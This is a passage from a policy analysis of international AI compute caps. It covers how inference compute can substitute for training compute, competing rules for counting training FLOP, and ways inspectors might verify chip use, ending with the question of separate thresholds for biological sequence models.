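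TPP is also an imperfect weight because it measures speed but ignores memory, and large models need a lot of memory to run. A country could choose slower chips with plenty of memory and get more useful inference out of its allocation than the TPP figure suggests. The MIRI draft partly avoids this by requiring monitoring for any cluster that exceeds either the speed or the memory of 16 H100s.

None of these designs gives a country separate annual budgets for training and inference. Aguirre describes a way to enforce such budgets, in which chips would stop working after a licensed amount of training or inference until an authority permitted more. He suggests this mainly as a way to switch off a dangerous model by refusing to renew its licence, but an authority could use the same mechanism to limit each company to a fixed amount of compute per year.

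## How far can inference compute replace training compute?

The MIRI draft limits training but not inference, so its protection depends on how much developers can gain by using more compute to run permitted models. If they can get the same results this way as they would from more training, a cap on training protects little.

Inference can replace training in three ways. A developer can let a model reason for longer about a problem or try the problem many times. It can run many copies of a model at once, perhaps on AI research. It can also train the next model on answers an existing model produced. Nearly all measurements of this substitution concern longer reasoning and repeated attempts.

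### Measuring an exchange rate

Researchers take models trained with different amounts of compute, vary how much inference compute each may use per problem, and look for combinations of training and inference compute that reach the same score. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with ten times as much, 10^25 FLOP, by using 15 times as much inference compute per problem.

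That rate applies to each answer. A developer trains a model once but pays for the extra inference every time someone uses it, so the total depends on how many answers it needs. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, give a formula for this. Suppose one model has $M$ times as many parameters as another, both train on $D_{\text{train}}$ tokens, and users need $D_{\text{inf}}$ tokens of ordinary answers. With the usual 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token and 2 for each inference token, the smaller model can multiply its inference by

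$$k = M + 3\,\frac{D_{\text{train}}}{D_{\text{inf}}}\,(M-1)$$

before it uses as much compute in total as the larger one.

A smaller model can use extra inference until its total compute matches that of a model with 14 times the parameters. If users need only 0.16 tokens for every training token, the smaller model can use about 258 times its ordinary inference, but if they need 22, it can use only about 16 times. Replacing training with inference is therefore much more attractive to someone who wants a few very good answers than to a company serving millions of people.

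### From board games to school mathematics

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, on the board game Hex. He saved 2,800 snapshots from different stages of training and played them against one another. On a 9 × 9 board, he also varied the size of the program's search before each move, from 1 node to 512. Each tenfold increase in training reduced the search needed to play equally well by a factor of about 15, down to the minimum of one node. Jones was surprised that search, which takes so little compute, could so easily replace training. His explanation was that a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the program for every position.

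Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), two researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, repeated and extended the experiment in *Trading off compute in training and inference*. They found that the rate at which search could replace training depended on how well the program played. Weak players needed about 40 times as much search to make up for a tenfold cut in training, while strong players needed about 13 times as much search to make up for a 40-fold cut. At perfect play, no further trade was possible.

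They also studied other techniques, and estimated what developers could do with language models of GPT-4's generation:

| Kind of task | Training reduced by a factor of | Inference per answer increased by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | about 10 | 10 to 100 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that split into easier parts | about 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Code and formal proofs that a computer can check cheaply | 1,000 to 10,000 | 100,000 to 1 million |

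The estimate for most language tasks excludes tasks that need particular facts or very specific skills. All three estimates are extrapolations from a few techniques, some of which the researchers could test only on games or images.

Snell and colleagues tested the exchange directly on 500 competition maths problems. They gave extra inference compute to a version of Google's PaLM 2 and compared it with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters. The smaller model either revised its own answers or searched through possible solutions, using a second model to score each step. The researchers sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the smaller model solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

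On easy and medium problems, a smaller model with extra inference often beat the larger model, especially when users needed few answers. On the hardest problems, extra inference hardly helped, and the larger model did better. These results probably overstate the benefit of extra inference somewhat, because the larger model got none and the researchers didn't count the compute they used to judge difficulty.

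Developers can also replace inference compute with training compute by training a smaller model on more text than usual. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that about 16 times as much training compute can cut inference compute by a factor of five in this way. A cap on inference alone would therefore push developers toward more training.

A developer who plans to have a model make many attempts at each problem has more reason to train a small model for a long time. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) counts $2Nk$ FLOP for each token position when a model with $N$ parameters makes $k$ attempts, so a model a tenth of the size can make ten times as many attempts with the same inference compute.

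### Reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the gains from inference compute in mathematics have become much larger. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters, using a well-chosen search method, beat one with 405 billion on a standard set of 500 maths problems. The best method depended on the model, the scoring model and the difficulty of the problem. The difference in size overstates the training compute saved, because a small model can train on more data per parameter and training the scoring model also takes compute.

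Reinforcement learning also uses training compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. Ord puts the model's post-training at about 10^26 FLOP and thinks it brought little improvement, though he calls this evidence inconclusive. If he is right, developers can't keep improving a model's reasoning indefinitely just by adding reinforcement learning.

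Ruiloba Portilla (2026) gives the most direct recent estimate of an exchange rate between training and inference compute in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, written during a MIRI fellowship. He compared public benchmark results for models with different amounts of training compute. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with around 10^25 needed 111,300. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but his two token counts differ by a factor of only 14.

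Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute. If the model with more training has three times as many parameters, each of its tokens takes three times as much compute, and the difference in inference compute shrinks to about a factor of five. His comparison also mixes models from different companies and years, so better data or methods may explain part of the gap.

OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison. The company released them together, and the larger took about nine times as much compute to train. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher at every inference budget. It also gained about five times as much from additional tokens on SciCode, a programming test, but the smaller model gained more on another benchmark, tau2-bench. He estimated each of these gains from just two settings, low and high effort, so the ratios between them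 are rough.

### GPT-6 Astra and 68 open problems

A larger inference budget can also help a frontier model solve new problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test of five models on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. Each model got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

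Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and reports that it solved five of the 68 problems across all attempts. The full set of attempts cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Astra solved problem 74 reliably, succeeding in all six attempts for between $47 and $271 each, but it solved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each. Epoch counted 172 completed attempts, all unsuccessful, on 56 of the 63 problems Astra never solved.

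This is good evidence that more inference produces more proofs, but it doesn't give an exchange rate between inference and training. The extra attempts had larger budgets, and Epoch also changed the agent's configuration, so the gain could come from longer attempts, more of them or a better setup. Epoch didn't give the other four models the same extra attempts. To measure how much training Astra's extra inference could replace, Epoch would have to give a less-trained model ten or a hundred times the inference budget and see whether it solved the same problems.

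An accidental budget overrun provides a slightly cleaner comparison. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Epoch metered it at an older model's rates (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had really cost $545 to $572. In that run, Astra disproved problem 1 for $405, but Epoch didn't count this result toward the score. With the same setup and one attempt per problem, raising the limit from $300 to about $550 would thus have increased the number of solutions from two to three. The comparison is still imperfect, because the agent saw the wrong remaining budget and may have paced its work differently.

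The error also affects the cost comparison. At Astra's real prices, the benchmark run must have cost about $37,000, since nearly all its attempts failed at the higher limit.

People and AI systems have since solved more of the problems. Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. That total doesn't show how much of the progress came from better training and how much from more inference.

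### Where extra attempts stop helping

If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 500 give a 99 per cent chance. If the model lacks an idea or fact that the problem requires, the chance of success per attempt, $p$, may be so close to zero that no practical number of attempts will help. Snell and colleagues saw this on their hardest problems.

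Repeated attempts also require a way to recognise the right answer. The proof checker Lean can pick one valid proof out of a thousand attempts, but nothing comparable exists for a business plan or a forecast. Villalobos and Atkinson found that repeated attempts can replace at most about 10 times the training compute when answers are hard to check, compared with 1,000 times when they are easy to check. Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. When Snell and colleagues had their model revise its answers without a good way to choose among them, it turned about 38 per cent of its correct answers into wrong ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that gains depend on the task and on how the system searches for and checks answers.

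Returns usually diminish before they disappear. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) projects accuracy from compute $x$ with a curve that levels off:

$$f(x)=\alpha+\beta\left(1-e^{-\gamma x^{\delta}}\right)$$

On such a curve, accuracy can approach $\alpha+\beta$ but never exceed it. Suppose extra inference can raise one model's score to at most 60 per cent, and that of a model with more training to at most 80 per cent. A developer can trade training for inference at a score of 50 per cent, but there is no exchange rate at 70 per cent because the model with less training can't reach that score.

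Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns among models from every period he examined. Newer models could generally use more tokens before their scores levelled off, so a limit measured today may be too low for next year's models.

### Why a fixed weight is only approximate

A pooled cap that simply adds up FLOP gives training and inference equal weight. But the experiments measure exchange in multiples. Let $T$ be training compute and $I$ the total inference compute for a given number of answers. If performance stays constant when $T^bI$ stays constant, a small cut in training requires extra inference of

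$$-\frac{dI}{dT}=b\,\frac{I}{T}$$

Jones's result, that a 10-fold change in training compute offsets a 15-fold change in inference compute, gives $b$ of about 1.2. A developer that uses 10^25 FLOP for training and another 10^25 for inference then needs about 1.2 FLOP of extra inference to replace 1 FLOP of training. A second developer that uses the same amount for training but only 10^23 FLOP for inference needs about 0.012. A weight that suits the first developer is therefore wrong by a factor of 100 for the second, even though $b$ is the same for both.

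The value of $b$ also varies. Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates for most language tasks run from 1 to 2, and the Hex results changed with the program's skill. All these rates compare only scores, and two systems that do equally well on maths problems may differ greatly in how much harm they can do.

### Many copies at once

Once a training run ends, its owner can use the same chips to run the finished model. The model in the earlier example has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. If training took 100 days, the same chips could generate about 3.5 million tokens a second, assuming they run as efficiently as in training. That would be enough for about 70,000 copies working at once, each generating 50 tokens a second. Ord quotes a much higher estimate from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects the chips used to train a frontier model to run millions of copies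 of it.

Longer reasoning and more copies compete for the same chips. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the owner can do only 1 per cent as many tasks. In the example, the 70,000 copies could then finish only as many tasks as 700 did before.

Copies could replace training compute if their research makes the compute needed for a given ability fall faster. But testing an idea usually requires training something, and a strict cap on training would restrict those tests too. None of the exchange rates above covers this kind of research, so it is the least certain way that inference might weaken a training cap. An annual inference budget would limit the total work the copies do, which Aguirre's speed limit does not.

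### Training on a model's own answers

Inference can also produce training data. For example, a developer might have a model write ten solutions to each programming problem, test them all and keep the best to train the next model. If both models have $N$ parameters, inference takes about $20N$ FLOP for every token kept, and training on that token takes about $6N$. A cap that counts only the training would leave out more than three-quarters of the compute.

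Reinforcement learning combines generation and training in a single process. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one pass through the model to generate each token, one to compare it with a reference model, and the usual compute for training on it. The total is about $10N$ FLOP per token, of which generation uses a fifth. How much a training cap restricts depends on whether it counts such inference as training.

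Ord worries most about a cycle in which developers use extra inference to improve a model's answers, train a new model to give those answers directly, and repeat. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. It played 25,000 games against itself, using search to improve on its neural network's moves, then trained the network to predict the moves the search would choose, and started again. After 40 days, its rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, the latter being about the level of a strong professional. The network had learned much of what the search found, but it was still far weaker on its own.

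Good moves in Go are easier to identify than good essays or research plans because a game of Go has a definite winner. Ord says the process may stall quickly for language models, and that by October 2025 no laboratory had visibly made it work for them. He cites reports that OpenAI may have used its o1 model to generate training data for o3, so companies may already be using part of this process.

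Ruiloba Portilla finds this more worrying than longer reasoning, but calls the evidence circumstantial. He estimates that the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of performance falls about 73-fold a year, which would make good synthetic data much cheaper. Other ways of averaging the same data give 27-fold and 32,000-fold, so the estimate is very unstable. Cheaper data makes the cycle easier to try, but isn't evidence that successive models would keep improving.

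### How developers divide their compute

Few public figures exist on this. Villalobos and Atkinson say that total inference compute over a model's lifetime often greatly exceeds its training compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that, in theory, an efficient company that can trade one for the other should spend similar amounts on each. This isn't a measurement of what any company does.

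In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out tasks over many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Developers may have given inference a larger share of their chips, but more efficient models and software could also have let the same chips run more agents.

None of these figures separates research experiments from final training runs or from serving users. A government would need that breakdown to set separate annual budgets, much as setting limits under the Montreal Protocol required each country's 1986 production figures. The split also determines how much compute a company could move from one use to another under a pooled cap. A company that divided 10^26 FLOP equally between training and inference could double its training compute if it stopped serving users. It would lose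 its revenue, but a government pursuing a military advantage might accept that.

### Does inference scaling undermine training thresholds?

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, February 2025) argued that rapid growth in inference could "derail" regulation based on training compute. By October, Ord had softened this to "potentially undermine". His example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. If the only rule were a training limit of 10^24 FLOP, the developer could comply and still match a system trained with a thousand times that amount.

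The extra inference might not take much compute for a single answer. Suppose the smaller model has 100 billion parameters and normally writes 1,000 tokens. Ten thousand times as much inference would take 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which 16 H100s at full speed could perform in about two minutes if they could do the work in parallel. A million such answers would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice as much as training the model. So Ord's concern is most serious for a few valuable or dangerous tasks. He gives the example of someone who needs information about acquiring chemical or biological weapons and doesn't want to offer the model to the public.

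Ord's figure of 10,000 times looks optimistic. Villalobos and Atkinson expected training compute to fall by a factor of 1,000 or more mainly for tasks whose answers are easy to check, and thought even those would need at least 100,000 times as much inference compute. For other tasks, they doubted that combining techniques would cut training compute by more than a factor of 100 to 1,000. Ord accepts that current methods often level off, but notes that companies keep extending the methods' range. For example, OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model at the time.

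Ruiloba Portilla replies that models with more training did better at every inference budget he examined, so the best performance still requires both training and inference compute. He concludes that training thresholds remain useful, though regulators should allow for what inference can add. His data come mostly from science and maths benchmarks, and he says they don't capture repeated sampling and filtering, which means generating many answers and checking them. This gap is serious because Villalobos and Atkinson expected inference to replace the most training through this method.

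Ord doesn't want to abandon thresholds either. He suggests testing models with large inference budgets before deciding how dangerous they are, and says the EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference into account. Regulators could also add a lower threshold for models that developers have trained to reason at length, for example by covering every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and those above 10^24 that have had such post-training. This would catch more of the models that benefit from extra inference, but Ord admits it would complicate the rules and blur a line that is now fairly clear.

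## Can training and inference be told apart?

Separate caps on training and inference need a rule that counts every operation under one cap or the other, and inspectors need a way to check that it was followed. Checking was easier for CFCs and halons, because a laboratory can identify the gas in a cylinder. The same chip can be used to train a model in the morning and to answer customers' questions in the afternoon, and some of its work serves both purposes.

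### Three counting rules

Aguirre's rule is the broadest. The appendixes to Keep the Future Human count every computation that could have changed the finished model, including the training of any model that generated some of its training data. They take the same approach to his limit on a single output.

The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, uses a narrower definition of training. A training run is any process that optimises an AI's parameters, and the examples include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and repeated self-play. The definition doesn't mention producing the training data.

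The European Commission (2025) takes a middle position in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. To find out whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, a developer should count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, apart from a list of exceptions. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

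| Does it count toward the finished model? | Aguirre | MIRI draft | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts the model makes during reinforcement learning | yes | probably | yes |
| Writing private training data with another model | yes | no | yes |
| Writing public training data with another model | yes | no | no |
| Training the larger model that a smaller one imitates | yes | no, a separate run | no |
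| Training a second model to score attempts | yes | no, a separate run | no |
| Failed trials that researchers discard | no | no, separate runs | no |

### The hard cases

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and the developer updates the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Making the attempts is inference, but the update depends on them.

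Generating the attempts that a model learns from can take nearly all the compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, that AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 to train on it. A rule that counted only the training step would have missed more than 99 per cent of the total.

Erben and colleagues suggest counting a computation as training if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Self-play counts because the current model generates each game. Creating a standard dataset doesn't, because any developer could reuse it. The test works well for reinforcement learning, but it seems to exclude the compute used to generate a dataset in advance with another model, however large that amount is.

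For such synthetic data, the European Commission counts everything the other model wrote, including what the developer threw away. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, all 100 count. Synthetic data that anyone can access is exempt, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. Aguirre makes no such exception. Taken literally, his rule would require a developer who trains on web pages to trace every AI-written page back to the model that wrote it, which nobody could do. He presents the rule as an ideal that simpler rules would approximate.

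Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Aguirre adds the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's total, so a model trained with the full 10^27 FLOP he allows could not legally be distilled into even a very small one. This is harsh, but the smaller model's abilities do come from the larger model's training.

Whether discarded experiments count as training compute may depend on whether a person or a program discards them. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model with 10^23 FLOP each and keeps the best. Aguirre counts only 10^23 FLOP if a researcher makes the choice, but seems to count all 10^24 if a program does. The MIRI draft lists large automated searches for good training settings as training runs, so it too might count all ten versions together. The European Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through lessons people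 learn from the results.

A model that learns while in use is even harder to classify. A company might update a model's parameters every night from that day's conversations. MIRI's definition covers this but doesn't specify when such a run ends, which matters if the limit applies to each run. The AI Act describes cumulative training compute as work done "prior to deployment". A system may also improve by saving notes and reading them later. This leaves its parameters unchanged, so it would count as inference under MIRI's definition even if the system became much more capable.

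### One model under all three rules

Suppose a model with a trillion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens of training data. By the usual approximations, writing them takes 10^25 FLOP, and training a model with 33 billion parameters on them takes about 10^24 FLOP. Training the larger model took 10^26 FLOP.

| Rule | FLOP counted toward the smaller model |
|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 |
| European Commission, if the data are public | 10^24 |
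| European Commission, if the data are private | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Aguirre | 1.11 × 10^26 |

The highest total is 111 times the lowest, although the model is the same in every row.

The run is exactly at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so it doesn't exceed it. Inspectors could still refuse it, because they see the training code and data in advance and a run of this size may use only techniques on an approved list. The draft's definition of AI methods includes data generation, so the list could restrict synthetic data that the FLOP count leaves out.

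Under the European Commission's rule, private data put the model over 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious risks and protect it from theft. But the Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 per cent, and this model is only 10 per cent over the threshold, so an honest estimate could fall on either side of it.

Aguirre's total is above his 10^25 threshold for registration and far below his ceiling. His rule suits a limit on a single system better than an annual budget, because it counts the larger model's training again for every smaller model. If a company made ten smaller models in this way, each with its own data, their totals would add up to 1.11 × 10^27 FLOP, although the company would have performed only 2.1 × 10^26.

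An annual budget should count each operation once, in the year it takes place. The remaining dispute is over whether the 10^25 FLOP of data generation counts against the training budget or the inference budget. If the company's training budget were 5 × 10^24 FLOP, it would use a fifth of that budget with data generation counted as inference, and more than twice the budget with it counted as training.

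Inference may also count as training later. A company could use a model to answer customers' questions one year and decide to train on the answers the next. Under the Commission's rule, the compute that produced those answers would then become part of a model's training compute. Feedstock poses a similar problem for the Montreal Protocol, but a factory can use each tonne only once, while a developer can train any number of models on the same text.

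MIRI's rule is the easiest to check, but in this example it leaves out ten-elevenths of the compute spent on the smaller model and its data. The Commission's rule better reflects what made the model capable, but to apply it, inspectors have to know what happened to the larger model's output.

Any of these definitions will need revising. Erben and colleagues say their advice would probably have been different a year earlier, before developers began spending much more on post-training. Revision can be slow even when one institution is in charge. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had not committed to updating its 10^25 threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

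### Checking what developers declare

The EU relies mainly on developers' own estimates, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those who break the rules. The European Commission lets them calculate training compute in either of two ways. The first uses the number of chips $N$, the time they ran $L$, their maximum speed $H$ and the share of that speed they achieved $U$:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

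The second is the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both, because the hardware figure usually includes everything the chips did, so a large gap may reveal work that the second figure leaves out. In the earlier example, if the same chips generated the data and trained the smaller model, the hardware figure would be 11 times the second.

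A treaty between rival governments would need stronger checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre records what its chips do, inspectors verify as much of the record as they can, and the operator shows that the unverified chip time is too short for a violation.

How much inspectors must verify depends on whether the limit applies to single training runs or to a yearly total. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, or 0.3 per cent of a year. To rule out one run of that size, inspectors would have to account for about 99.7 per cent of the data centre's time. Under an annual training budget of 10^26 FLOP, missing the same 28 hours would be an error of only 1 per cent of the budget.

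Inspectors could test the record by repeating a sample of the declared work. For a training run, they would start from a saved copy of the model, run the declared code on the declared data for a short stretch, and compare the result with the next saved copy. If 1 per cent of the entries are false and repeating the work always exposes a false entry, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

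Repeating work requires the model and its data, which companies and governments guard closely. Scher and Thiergart say the checks would have to take place in a data centre that every party trusts not to leak secrets, which they think would be difficult to arrange. Repeating an inference job shows that a model wrote certain text, but not whether anyone later trained on it. Employees may know whether they did, so interviews and protection for whistleblowers would be especially useful under a rule like the Commission's.

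### Power, networks and links between chips

Power use and traffic between chips might also help inspectors tell training from inference without seeing any code. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together, while power use during inference follows customers' demand. But Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify work from power use if a government were trying to hide what its chips are doing. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could record what known training and inference jobs look like at that site.

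Published error rates for sorting training from inference are hard to find. Tests on cooperative users would be weak evidence of how well the sorting works against a government trying to hide what it is running.

Limiting the links between chips looks more promising. When many chips train one model together, they repeatedly exchange corrections to its parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a full set of corrections at two bytes each is 200 gigabytes. If the same chips answered questions at 100,000 tokens a second, with four bytes per token, they would send out 0.4 megabytes a second. So one full set of corrections contains as much data as nearly six days of answers.

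Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The group could run a large model for customers but couldn't usefully join a larger training run. This is still a proposal, but they think it would need physical access to the chips and only minor changes to existing technology.

A group of 128 chips could also train a model by itself. At MIRI's assumed speed, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months and 10^25 in two and a half years. Link limits would therefore help enforce a ceiling of 10^25 much better than MIRI's lower one. They will also be less effective if developers find ways to train with less communication, which is one reason the MIRI draft would restrict research on decentralised training. Link limits also can't separate synthetic data from answers to customers, because both leave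 the group as text.

### Special hardware

A secure processor attached to each AI chip could check the chip's work. It might compare the chip's memory with the declared job without revealing the contents to inspectors, or control which other chips it can communicate with. A protective case would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, the MIRI draft reported no known significant progress on secure on-chip controls and gave two to five more years as the likely development time.

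Chips suited only to inference would make the boundary between training and inference partly physical. Inspectors could limit training by counting the chips capable of it, without monitoring what the others do. Companies already sell chips designed mainly for inference, but a treaty would need chips that can't train models at all, or that train them too slowly to matter. The chip company Taalas comes closer by building a particular model into the silicon. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the tools that governments should start developing early, since most of the methods they describe need years of work.

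Even perfect inference-only chips would not enforce the Commission's definition, because developers could still use them to generate training data. They also would not affect the millions of general-purpose chips already in use.

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, five limit links between chips and three include repeating declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a combination of these methods to prevent violations at monitored sites. But as a last resort, they rely on inspectors being able to cut the power if they can't tell what the chips are doing. The MIRI draft has the same fallback. Cutting the power makes the training limit enforceable, but it doesn't show that inspectors could tell training from inference while the chips are running.

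### When inspectors get it wrong

Inspectors can mistake inference for training, and vice versa. If they classify the work of 1,000 data centres every day and wrongly report training 1 per cent of the time, they will raise about ten false alarms a day even if nobody breaks the rules. Requiring stronger evidence would reduce false alarms, but inspectors would miss more real violations.

A small sorting error in the larger basket can be large relative to the smaller one. Suppose a country's annual budgets are 9 × 10^26 FLOP for inference and 10^26 for training. If 5 per cent of what inspectors accept as inference is really training, that is 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or almost half the training budget. The sorting has to become more accurate as a country's AI industry shifts toward inference.

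### Counting chips without sorting their work

A pooled annual budget avoids this problem. Inspectors count the chips and multiply by their maximum speed and the time they are switched on. Ten thousand H100s running all year could perform at most about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the operator wants only the work its chips actually did to count against its budget, inspectors also have to measure how busy the chips were, but not what they were computing. In the synthetic-data example, the company uses 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of its budget that year, however anyone labels the work.

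This is closer to what international inspectors already do. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to the MIRI draft. Cameras and seals can show that chips haven't left a building, but not what the chips are computing.

Counting chips is still a large task. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but found the data centres that house only about 15 per cent. Governments could find more by demanding sales records and inspecting sites. Separate caps on training and inference would need the same count, and regulators would also have to sort the work into the two categories.

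The saving is smaller if the treaty also limits the size of each training run. Inspectors can't distinguish 300 runs of 10^24 FLOP from one run of 3 × 10^26 by counting chips, so they would have to examine what the chips are computing anyway. Since users could put a whole pooled budget into training, keeping training below 10^26 FLOP would require a pooled cap of 10^26, which leaves little for inference.

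A treaty with separate caps could reduce the need to sort compute by counting all of it as training unless the operator proves it was inference. If a company used 10^26 FLOP in a year and proved that 9 × 10^25 was inference, the other 10^25 would count against its training budget. The Montreal Protocol has a similar precaution, which is to use the highest value for a chemical with an uncertain ODP. The rule would give companies a reason to cooperate with inspectors, and it would cost far less than switching off every chip whose work inspectors can't verify.

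It would be hardest on military and intelligence agencies, which have the most reason to keep inspectors away from their computers. The MIRI draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but warns that other countries may think this unfair.

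## Should biology models and other specialised systems have their own cap?

The largest biology models use so little compute that a pooled cap would hardly affect them. Giving biology its own cap could either restrict a field in which misuse might kill many people or reserve compute for useful research that would otherwise compete with chatbots for allowance.

### How little compute biology uses

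Biological sequence models learn from the letters that represent DNA or proteins, much as language models learn from text. Some predict which mutations cause disease, and others design new proteins. The table compares five of the largest against an annual allowance of 10^27 FLOP.

| Model | Learns from | Training FLOP | Share of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 | 0.23% |
| EDEN (largest version) | DNA | 1.95 × 10^24 | 0.20% |
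| ESM3 (largest version) | proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | 0.11% |
| xTrimo (largest version) | proteins | 6.0 × 10^23 | 0.06% |
| ESMC 6B | proteins | 2.37 × 10^23 | 0.02% |

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues estimated the figures for Evo 2, ESM3 and xTrimo in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. Basecamp Research, which developed EDEN, published the figure for that model in January 2026. The last figure comes from AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B*, a copy of the developer's description of a model released in 2026.

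A developer could train all five using about 0.6 per cent of the allowance. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times as much as EDEN, although Basecamp Research compares the two models' scale. Most biology models are far smaller than these five. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) estimates that one version of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, took about 10^21 FLOP to train.

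The ESM3 figure is uncertain. Brixi and colleagues list 98 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, which gives only 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual approximation. The developer may have trained on some of the data more than once, which would raise the total. The lower figure is within MIRI's training limit of 10^24 FLOP, and the higher one is just over it.

Drafters could keep a single pool and give biology a larger weight. If each FLOP of biological training counted as 100, Evo 2 would use 22.5 per cent of the allowance instead of 0.23 per cent. Most universities would then be unable to train such models, but a government that wanted one could still give up enough general compute to train it. Drafters would also have to justify the number 100, and they have no measure like the ODP to base it on.

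### A lower threshold for a dangerous field

The United States briefly had a separate reporting threshold for biology models. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Developers had to report on their cybersecurity, their red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find dangerous behaviour) and other risk management, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

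All five models in the table are above 10^23, but even Evo 2 is 44 times below the general threshold. The lower threshold therefore covered a field that the general one would have missed.

But the order only required reports. A cap of 10^23 FLOP on each run would have prohibited all five models, including those researchers now use to study disease. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, recommends using training compute as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, because compute doesn't measure every risk. This seems right for biology, where filing a report would burden researchers far less than losing a model.

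### Reserving compute for useful work

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, takes the opposite approach. Article IV(4) lets the technical body exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head considers safe. An exempt training run could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the technical body could presume approval. The United States or China could veto any exemption.

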